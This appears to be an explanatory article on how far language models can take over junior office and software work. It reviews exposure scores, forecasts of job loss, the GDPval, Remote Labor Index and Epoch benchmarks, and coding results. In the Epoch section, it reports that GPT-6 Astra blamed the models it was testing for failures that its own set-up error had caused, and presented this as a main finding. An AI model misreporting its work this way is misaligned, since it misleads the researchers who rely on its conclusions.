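# Which junior white-collar tasks language models can take over, and which they cannot

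## What does it take for a model to displace a junior worker?

Offices have long given their simplest work to their newest employees. First-year lawyers read through many documents, junior programmers fix small bugs, and marketing assistants rewrite product descriptions. Someone more senior checks their work before it goes out. Language models have been able to attempt much of this work since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and economists, employers and AI companies have argued about how many junior jobs will remain.

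A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions, so that it can produce a summary, a letter or a piece of code in seconds when asked. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a browser, files and code, until a task is finished. A chatbot can explain how to total last quarter's sales, but an agent can open the spreadsheet, do the sums, draw the chart and save the slides, which is the work an employer wants done.

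A junior worker here means someone in the first years of an occupation who does defined tasks under a senior's review. (Payroll studies use ages 22 to 25 as a stand-in.) The salary pays for both the junior's work and their learning. The work comes in pieces with a clear brief and a result that a senior can check in less time than it would take to produce. The learning prepares the junior for more senior work: a trainee who reads leases this year should be able to negotiate them in five years. A model can substitute for the work but not the learning, so a firm that uses one to read its leases has to find its future negotiators some other way.

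### Three claims that people run together

A model displaces junior workers when paid human work falls because the model does it. This includes posts an employer leaves unfilled and commissions a client never sends. In a law firm whose trainees summarise leases, a decent test can show whether a model writes accurate summaries. The firm will use the model only if partners trust the output, clients accept it, somebody answers for mistakes, and the saving exceeds the cost of checking. Even then, the firm may still hire six trainees next autumn because it now takes on more leases or had other work waiting. If it hires four instead, the model has displaced two people, even though nobody lost a job.

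Whether a model can do a task, whether employers hand the task over to it, and whether fewer people have work are separate questions. Each needs its own evidence: test scores for capability, usage records for adoption, and payrolls for employment.

AI could become able to do much of knowledge work without a comparable fall in employment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *What will our economic future look like?* in September 2026. In the middle of its three scenarios, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) adds that in this scenario employers use AI for 12% of tasks in the whole economy and white-collar employment falls by about 4%. The three percentages have different bases and depend on assumptions chosen by Anthropic's economists, so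 they illustrate a possible outcome but are not evidence of what will happen.

### How economists score exposure

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as a reconciled account. A job is a set of tasks plus responsibility for them. The standard catalogue of both is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that covers about 1,000 occupations, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

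Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. One widely used set of scores comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had human raters and GPT-4 go through the government's lists of occupational tasks and judge whether a language model could cut the time each task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A task counts 1 if an ordinary chat model would be enough, 0.5 if it would need more software built around the model, and 0 if neither would save that much time. An occupation's score, called β (beta), is the average over its tasks. For example, if a chat model would halve the time for four of an occupation's ten tasks, four more would need the extra software, and neither would be enough for the other two, β is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.6.

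The 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the people in the occupation will lose their jobs, or even that a model could do 60% of their work, since a task that takes half the time still occupies a person for the other half. Each occupation also has only one score, so the score alone cannot predict different outcomes for a bookkeeper of 23 and a bookkeeper of 50. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the GPT-4 ratings to sort US occupations into five groups by exposure, and finds that only young workers have fallen behind in the exposed ones.

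The underlying task lists are also coarse. Epoch AI criticizes the entry for computer research scientists, which includes the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". A rater has to guess which problems this covers. A model may handle the easy instances of such a broad task and fail on the hard ones, but the task gets only one rating.

Exposure also concerns what models could do, and actual use is much lower. The Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory matched millions of Claude conversations against 800 occupations. According to Fortune's *The white-collar jobs most exposed to AI, according to Anthropic's own data* (2026), they found that AI could in theory automate 94% of computer and mathematical tasks but was handling about 33% of them. The 33% figure probably understates use, since people also do such work with other companies'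 models.

### Automating and complementary use

A person can use a model to do a task for them (automating use) or to help them do it (complementary use). In Anthropic's example of a nurse, software may take over charting vital signs and ordering supplies, and may help her draft discharge instructions, which she still issues, but it cannot bathe a patient. Software also brings new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

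Epoch AI rates tasks in AI research from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and the person supervises and approves. For junior work, the step from 3 to 4 may matter most, because senior workers already supervise and approve what juniors do.

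Researchers have measured this at scale with the Anthropic Economic Index, which links Claude conversations to tasks in the government database and labels each as "automative" or "augmentative". Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these labels but replace "augmentative" with "complementary", because "augmenting" already has a technical meaning in growth theory. Their main results use the March 2025 release, which covers only Anthropic's consumer app. Later releases add the traffic that companies send through their own software.

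The labels describe conversations, so they are limited evidence about jobs. An analyst who has Claude write a whole report and then goes home early has automated a task but still has a job. If an editor uses Claude as a helper and gets through twice as many manuscripts, the employer may no longer need a second editor.

### Why a job can outlast half its tasks

A small hypothetical bookkeeping firm has 100 client accounts. Each takes four hours of junior time a week, two for entering and matching invoices and two for calling clients about missing papers and sorting out entries that do not match. Ten juniors working 40 hours each cover the work. The firm charges $400 a week per account, half for the juniors' time and half for everything else.

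Now a model takes over the invoices at negligible cost. Half of the job's tasks are gone, but the job still exists because somebody has to call the clients. Each junior can look after twice as many accounts, so the number of juniors the firm needs depends on how many accounts it has, which depends partly on price. Suppose the firm passes on the whole saving and charges $300.

| Accounts at the new price | Junior hours a week | Juniors needed |
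|---|---|---|
| 100 (no new demand) | 200 | 5 |
| 133 (clients spend the same in total) | 267 | 6.7 |
| 200 (demand doubles) | 400 | 10 |
| 250 | 500 | 12.5 |

Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note in a footnote that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on how elastic demand is for its output.

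The bookkeeping case also shows why it can be especially hard for demand to grow enough to keep juniors employed. Their time made up only half of the price, so halving it cut the bill by a quarter, and demand would have to double in response to that discount to keep all ten employed. If junior time had made up the whole price, the bill would have halved, and clients would only have needed to keep their total spending the same.

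The hopeful version of the argument relies on the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, applies it to law. If AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, legal services become cheaper, more people buy them, and the profession may grow. Lichtenberg objects that new demand takes time to appear and workers need time to retrain, while AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. He adds that a larger market for legal services could be good for partners and still bad for first-year associates, whose document review a model now does.

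A further difficulty is that much junior office work is never sold. No company wants twice as many expense claims processed just because processing has become cheaper. Where demand can grow, much depends on managers. Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Policy Framework, describes the choice as producing the same output with fewer people or doing more with the same number, and urges firms to decide in advance how to use freed-up time so that they do not cut staff by default.

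### The forecast that made the question public

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The article named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. In its account, employers would stop opening posts and refilling vacant ones, and then replace people with agents.

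Amodei's warning was about employment, but the evidence for it at the time was mostly about what models could do. Of the recent job cuts at large companies that Axios listed, only CrowdStrike's 500 came with a company statement that cited AI. Anthropic's research at that point showed that people mainly used models for help with their work, though Amodei expected this to shift towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less". He runs a company that sells the technology, and he acknowledged that critics saw the warning as hype.

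Amodei has since changed the argument around the forecast but has not withdrawn the number. He repeated it in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the subject of Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026). In May 2026, speaking in New York with JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon, he drew on Jevons to argue that if a model automates 90% of a job, people will spend the whole working day on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. By the same arithmetic as for the bookkeeping firm, keeping everyone employed would then take ten times the output. Amodei also warned, as Lichtenberg reported, that the speed of AI could strain the economy's usual ability to adjust.

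By June Amodei was again emphasizing job loss. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, and added in a footnote that the pace of the technology might overwhelm the usual adaptive mechanisms, such as Jevons' paradox. The essay gives no percentage. When asked in a Bloomberg interview whether his forecast of one half still stood, he answered "I'm still the same order of concern" and declined to revise the figure, according to Telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions of jobs*.

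McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, is calmer. In July 2026 he argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June, and that workers in jobs with many tasks that people automate with Claude had fared no worse on unemployment than other workers. His explanation was that the government's database lists no occupation for which Claude handles every task (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He conceded that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened. The unemployment rate is a poor test of a forecast about entry-level jobs, since a graduate who takes café work because no firm is hiring analysts counts as employed.

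Anthropic's economists published three scenarios that September, and only the extreme one reaches Amodei's range for unemployment, at nearly 12% in 2030. In that scenario, AI does almost a third of the economy's work and white-collar employment falls by more than 20%. The scenarios divide workers into knowledge workers and everyone else, with no separate figure for juniors, so they can't be used to test Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. Some of the outside economists who read the draft thought the extreme scenario should be treated as a thought experiment, and some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

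## How is a model's work compared with a professional's?

Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's scenarios both depend on how well models do office work. One way to test this is to give a model an assignment that a professional has already finished and have people compare the two results. This is better evidence than exposure scores, which record only what raters think a model could speed up.

Since 2025, three groups have built tests of this kind, and their 2026 results seem hard to reconcile. On GDPval, OpenAI's test, experts judged a leading model's work at least as good as a professional's about 74% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, the best model scored 15.8%. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, and no model met its standard.

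### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's attempt to cover the desk work that contributes most to the US economy. It includes the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP and, within each sector, the occupations with the largest total pay, leaving out those where less than 60% of the work is digital. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also order clerks, medical secretaries and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, modelled on their own work.

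Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished item that a client or manager receives. The average task takes a professional seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives examples. An account manager at a medical equipment maker has to draw up a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices. A representative at a government agency has to answer an emailed question about a retirement savings plan.

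To grade a model, OpenAI recruits other experts from the same occupation. Each grader sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables, which takes over an hour on average. Human graders cover 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. For the launch results, each model attempted each task three times and three people graded every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

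The main figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's deliverable as good as or better than the professional's. When GDPval launched in September 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6%. The top model reached roughly 74% in Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* slides (2026) for ICLR, a machine learning conference. Brand and Burnham give that score to GPT-5.2 Pro as of February 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best models would probably score higher now.

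A model's score depends on whether ties count in its favor. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, so it lost about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort, a cheaper setting, had 50% wins and 21% ties. The two are three points apart when ties count and ten points apart on wins alone. Epoch AI, which republishes OpenAI's leaderboard, shows wins alone by default, so the same model can be reported with two quite different scores. Counting ties for the model also means that a score of 50% is a little short of equality with professionals. If a model and a professional were equally good and graders called 14% of comparisons ties, the model would win 43%, lose 43% and score 57%.

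### What GDPval's graders reward

The launch scores varied widely by file type. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory on real-world knowledge* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% for plain text, 45% for Excel files, 46% for PDFs, 48% for PowerPoint presentations and 50% for a mixed group of other formats. GPT-5 had 22% for plain text, 36% for Excel and 49% for the mixed group. The low plain-text scores seem odd at first, because language models are built to produce plain text.

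The Decoder suspects that neat formatting sways graders, and that models lose this advantage when the output is plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues point to another possible reason: plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and to be of different kinds. Their experiment with GPT-5 shows that presentation affects the score. They added a general instruction telling the model to check its work and to view its files as images before submitting them. This eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A manager would also mark down a PDF full of black squares, so some of what looks like a bias towards layout is a fair judgment of quality. But the same graders might overlook a wrong figure in a handsome slide, and the win-or-tie rate can't distinguish that bias from fair judgment.

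The graders also wrote down their reasons. Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok most often lost because they did not fully follow the instructions, while GPT-5 most often lost because of formatting. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not supply it. All the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

A win-or-tie rate counts a loss over an ugly table the same as a loss over a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer, recommending fraud or suggesting something physically harmful. The economists behind the podcast Justified Posteriors point out that 2.7% of the models' losses came from catastrophic errors, and they presume that people make such errors far less often.

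Experts comparing the same work reached the same verdict only 71% of the time. With almost 2,000 comparisons per model, random disagreement largely cancels out, so a rise from 48% to 74% is far too large to be noise. But adding comparisons doesn't cancel out a preference that most graders share. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who had used these models could have guessed which deliverable came from one, and might have marked it down for that.

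OpenAI also trained a model to do the grading, which is much cheaper. The model agrees with the human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than they agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues don't regard it as a full substitute for them.

The tasks are not fully realistic, because the professionals who wrote them put everything the model needs into the request. OpenAI left out work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down), proprietary software or communication between people. When it gave models less context, their performance fell. Brand and Burnham found a smaller flaw in the published tasks. About 5% are set at a date that has now passed, such as a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can look up what actually happened.

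### The GDPval-AA ranking

Unlike GDPval, GDPval-AA compares models' work with each other's, not with professionals'. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis runs the models on GDPval's public tasks, all with the same software around them. A Google model, Gemini 3 Pro at the time of Brand and Burnham's review, then judges the models' deliverables against each other.

The result is an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. On the usual scale, if one model's rating is *d* points above another's, the odds that a judge prefers its work are 10^(*d*/400) to 1. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 200 means about three to one. An employer cannot learn from such a rating whether either model is as good as a person, because a model could lead by 400 points and still lose to every competent accountant if the other model were even worse.

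Brand and Burnham used the ranking to guess how Claude Opus 4.6 would do on OpenAI's own test. The model was well ahead of GPT-5.2 running at its highest effort on GDPval-AA, so they thought it might score above 74% if OpenAI had human experts grade it. That is a reasonable use of the ranking, but human experts would still have to do the grading to check the guess.

### The Remote Labor Index

OpenAI asked experts to write tasks, whereas *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started from work that people had already been paid for. The team, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere and, after filtering, had 240 in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture,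 video, audio, graphic design and data analysis.

Each project has a brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable, and the hours and price that the professional reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The team dropped work that needs contact with a client, work whose results take time to show (such as improving a website's search ranking) and work that evaluators can't easily view in a browser (such as the server side of a web application). This pushed the set towards things that people can see or hear.

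An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own deliverable. Human evaluators then choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's deliverable falls short of the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It passes on the same terms and is better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects that earn the second or third verdict. The team first tried scoring each project against a detailed list of requirements, but a design could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, so evaluators now judge each project as a whole.

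Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agree more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. Much of that gap arises because almost every deliverable in their study fails, so evaluators rarely have to make a close call. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree on 94% of them (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.942). The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree on borderline work, which newer models are likely to produce more of.

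The automation rate also gives a $20 job and a $10,000 job equal weight. The team's second measure, "autoflation", corrects for this. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if each one goes to the cheapest provider able to complete it. Suppose a set had two projects, for which people charged $200 and $1,000, and an agent could do only the smaller one, for $20. The automation rate would be 50%, but the total cost would fall from $1,200 to $1,020, an autoflation of 15%.

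### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the team released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* had reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 had come out by November. Many people still quote the outdated low single-digit scores, which Epoch AI's benchmark catalogue also gave in its *Remote Labor Index* entry.

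Some of the increase comes from giving the agents more time and better tools. The team told Brand and Burnham that in the first round agents had an hour per project and few of the relevant programs installed. By mid-2026 an agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, which it could operate through screenshots, clicks and typing. Extra time and software were probably not the main cause, though, because the team had already made large upgrades of this kind before it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still reached only about 4%.

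The 2026 agents also worked in pairs, in what the Center for AI Safety calls a worker-critic loop. One agent does the project. Another checks the files against the brief, as a demanding client would, and sends them back for changes until it finds no more problems or the budget runs out. The center found that agents tend to overrate their own work, and that the critic improves it. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word. Because the loop arrived at the same time as stronger models, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from each.

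Some press coverage gives Fable 5's pass rate as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology press report, explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation when only 218 of the 240 projects had been graded. The other 22 were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, and if Fable 5 had failed all of them, its rate would have been 14.6%. Both rates fit 35 passes. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 passes out of 240, so evaluators probably graded the remaining projects afterwards and passed three of them. On any of these counts, Fable 5 was well ahead of every other model but failed more than four projects in five.

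### Why people still have to do the grading

Evaluating video edits and floor plans by hand is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. An advanced agent served as the judge. It opened the model's and the professional's deliverables in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The center set the judge's strictness so that it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human evaluators had. The judge then graded two models it had not seen before.

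| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overestimated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by more than two, though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. According to the center, the judge erred because checking such a deliverable takes the same skills as making it, and agents are still weak at operating professional software. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a room that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge that looked only at the picture would miss what a person would notice on opening the 3D file.

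Judges of this kind are therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding how many projects a model can complete. GDPval-AA uses a different judge on different tasks and may have smaller errors, but it only ranks models.

The human grading also has limits. The Remote Labor Index team has made only ten of its 240 projects public, to keep developers from training models on the rest. Epoch AI's catalogue labels the index "Not enough info". Brand and Burnham also wonder how far graders on either test think like paying customers and how far they react to surface qualities. The team tells its evaluators to take the view of a reasonable client, but Brand and Burnham found little other detail on how the comparisons work.

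### Longer projects are not harder

For programming tasks, researchers often sum up a model's ability as a time horizon, the longest task, measured in hours of human work, that it can reliably complete. This makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long professionals had needed, the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models still can't transcribe music or playtest a live game, which take a skilled person little time, but in minutes they can finish some digital art and some programs that would take a person hours.

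So a manager can't use the length of a junior task to predict whether a model can do it. In February, Brand and Burnham attributed the very low scores on the Remote Labor Index partly to the length of its projects (29 hours on average, against seven for GDPval) and partly to models' general weakness at anything other than text. Since length doesn't predict success, only the second reason still looks strong. A third test in their review, Mercor's APEX-Agents, also weakens the explanation based on length. Its tasks for investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers take only about two hours, yet the best model at the time scored 30%, far below the 74% on GDPval's longer tasks.

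### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch AI's approach is closest to what a sceptical employer might try. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over his own regular tasks to AI agents, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* presents this as a method that others could copy: pick tasks that people do in their jobs, see how well AI does them, and check again at regular intervals.

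Epoch then turned the exercise into a regular test. For the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results by hand against its own standards, using a rubric (a list of requirements that graders tick off one by one).

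*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that work by the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. The paper still counts every task as a failure. Epoch would have rejected the same work or sent it back for revision if a member of staff had submitted it.

The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and badly on tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a main finding about the models, although its own set-up mistake had caused them. This error is more serious than a badly drawn chart because it would have misled a senior researcher who read only the conclusions.

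A model that meets 65% of the items cannot necessarily do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say that the models may be meeting mostly the easier items. For instance, they can come up with promising research directions but struggle to turn one into an experiment that somebody could run. Also, some work has to meet every requirement. If a report has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65%, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

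| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that the whole report passes |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 96% | 66% |

Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others. But the pattern would explain how models can improve for years while finishing hardly any reports, and then finish many within a short time. Hong and colleagues expect something similar, with people handing a task over to a model once it does that task well enough.

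Epoch has dropped one task, drawing a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch has also partly automated that step in its daily work. Models pass none of the remaining tasks, but this is partly because the test drops tasks once models can do them. Models can do some of Epoch's work, even though the current test can't show it.

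The follow-up of 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports tests of those two models and four others. None met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capability. The sample is small, with eleven tasks from one research organisation, and an insurance office would have a different list. But of the three tests, this one provides the most recent evidence on whether today's best models can work unsupervised at a demanding employer.

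### Why the three results differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch Automation Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 240 freelance projects, mostly with visual results | 11 tasks from Epoch's own work |
| What the model gets | Everything it needs and nothing else | Everything it needs and nothing else | About what a new employee gets |
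| Pass mark | Graders like it at least as much as the professional's | As good as the professional's, and a client would accept it | Usable as it stands, by the standard for employees |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Epoch |
| Best result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) | No task passed, 65% of items met (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

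The gap between 74% and 15.8% is mostly due to the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues accept that models are close to people on writing, web research and administrative tasks, the kind of work that makes up most of GDPval. They built the Remote Labor Index to cover the rest of the freelance market, including work such as animated advertisements and 3D models of jewellery. GDPval is therefore more relevant to someone starting out in an accounts department, and the Remote Labor Index to a junior animator.

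The work in GDPval and Epoch's test is more alike, but they differ in how much of it somebody has done before the model starts. A GDPval task comes with a precise request and the right files. In Epoch's test, the model has to work out the house style from examples and decide which experiment would be informative. In APEX-Agents, the model also has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and files about other clients, although the benchmark's makers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models. In an ordinary office, somebody has to turn "can you look into this?" into a precise request, but on GDPval the expert who wrote the task has already done so.

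The pass marks differ as well. A GDPval grader picks the better of two documents, which is an imperfect guide to whether a manager could use the work. The better document may still need an hour of corrections, and a model's memo may lose to an excellent one by a veteran and still be good enough to send. Epoch's pass mark is absolute and much stricter. It is also stricter than what most employers ask of beginners, since a senior expects to send a junior's first draft back with comments.

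None of the three groups compared a model with a junior. GDPval's professionals average 14 years in their occupation, and the Remote Labor Index's freelancers averaged 2,341 hours of work on Upwork. A first-year employee would presumably also lose many comparisons with these professionals, though how many is unknown. A model's 74% win-or-tie rate against veterans may therefore understate how well it would do against a new graduate on the same self-contained task. But the rate doesn't measure what the graduate does between tasks, such as asking the client what they meant. A host of Justified Posteriors argues that this kind of coordination is the core of many office jobs, and that the reports and slides are by-products.

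Brand and Burnham reached a similar conclusion in February, when the top scores were 74%, 30% and 4%. They expected models that did better on such tests to be more useful in practice, but mainly as help with separate tasks. They thought even a model with a perfect score would change office work the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

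## Can models do a junior software developer's work?

All three tests in the previous section needed people to inspect the finished work. In software, a program can do part of the inspection by running the code and checking the result. AI companies can therefore train models on coding problems that are marked automatically. This has helped models improve faster at coding than at work with no clear test of success, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

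A junior developer mostly fixes bugs that users have reported, adds small features, writes tests, moves old code to a newer library or language (a migration), and revises this work after a senior developer comments on it. The team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. A developer proposes a change by opening a pull request. Colleagues review it, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, merges it into the program or rejects it.

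Models now fix bugs and add small features correctly most of the time when the request is clear, and they have completed migrations that employers would not have paid people to do. There is less evidence on how well they write tests and respond to reviewers.

### Reported bugs and small features

Many coding benchmarks are built from changes that developers have already made to real repositories, such as bug fixes. The benchmark's makers restore the code to its state just before the change. The model gets this code and the bug report, and has to write its own change, called a patch. The patch must pass the tests that failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, which check whether the bug is gone. It must also pass the tests that passed both before and after the fix, which check whether the patch has broken something else.

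SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI published in September 2025, applies this method to 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, including private code from start-ups. The human solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files, which is more than a new hire's first tasks usually involve. The best model at launch, GPT-5, solved about 23% of the tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported a score of about 78% for Claude Mythos Preview. The task descriptions are clearer than many real requests, though, because Scale AI had people add requirements to the original bug reports so that a developer could solve each task from the text alone.

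Terminal-Bench tests models on the work that surrounds writing code, using the command line, where developers install software, run programs and repair broken set-ups. Each task comes with a written instruction and its own sealed-off computer, and automatic tests check the state of that computer when the model finishes.

OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares several models on Terminal-Bench and other coding tests, but not on SWE-Bench Pro.

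| Test (scores in %) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 19.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.4 | 43.6 |
| OpenAI's internal database migrations | 63.9 | 57.8 | not given | not given |

Google's small Flash model matches the leading models on DeepSWE but solves only a third as much of Terminal-Bench as they do, so an employer who looked at only one test would badly misjudge how well it does on the other. Each score is the model's highest at any effort setting, so a company using a cheaper setting should expect lower scores. Newer versions of Astra and Fable have since come out.

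### The Ruby on Rails runs

Public benchmarks favour difficult problems, but much junior work is routine changes to ordinary web applications. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested 17 models on 21 small tasks in Writebook, an existing application built with Ruby on Rails, a popular web toolkit. Each model made 63 runs, three per task, and hidden checks determined whether each run succeeded.

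Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, or 92%. Each model attempted 21 tasks three times. Fable 5.1 failed all three runs of one task and only two of the 60 runs on the other 20. Its 63 runs cost $75, a little over a dollar each, and the median run took 5.4 minutes. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in 52 runs for $3.31 in total.

The model's output is good enough to replace a junior developer's first draft for tidy, well-described changes of this size. But the sample is small, and Kryukov and Petrov are preparing larger and more realistic tasks because the top models can already do nearly all of these.

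They also recorded whether a model thought of the built-in Rails feature that an ideal solution to each task would use, which pass marks don't measure. Fable 5.1 did so unprompted in 26 of its 63 runs (41%), the best result so far. In eight runs it wrote its own replacement for the feature. The replacement may work well today, but the next developer has to read and maintain code that the company did not need. A senior reviewing a junior's pull request would normally point this out.

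### Migrating half a million lines

Code migrations used to be a typical chore for junior staff, and managers often postponed them for years. Engineer's Codex (2026) explains in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* that migrations suit agents because the existing program serves as the specification, so a developer can check the new version against the old one. The newsletter mentions Asana and Airbnb, which both used AI for long-delayed test migrations.

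In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had Claude translate his program Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes with memory kept causing crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days, using about $165,000 of model time at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year.

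Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so he had an interest in a good result. Outsiders can check some of his account, including his claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, already runs on the Rust version. Willison (2026) supports this claim, having searched his installed copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that had not yet been officially released.

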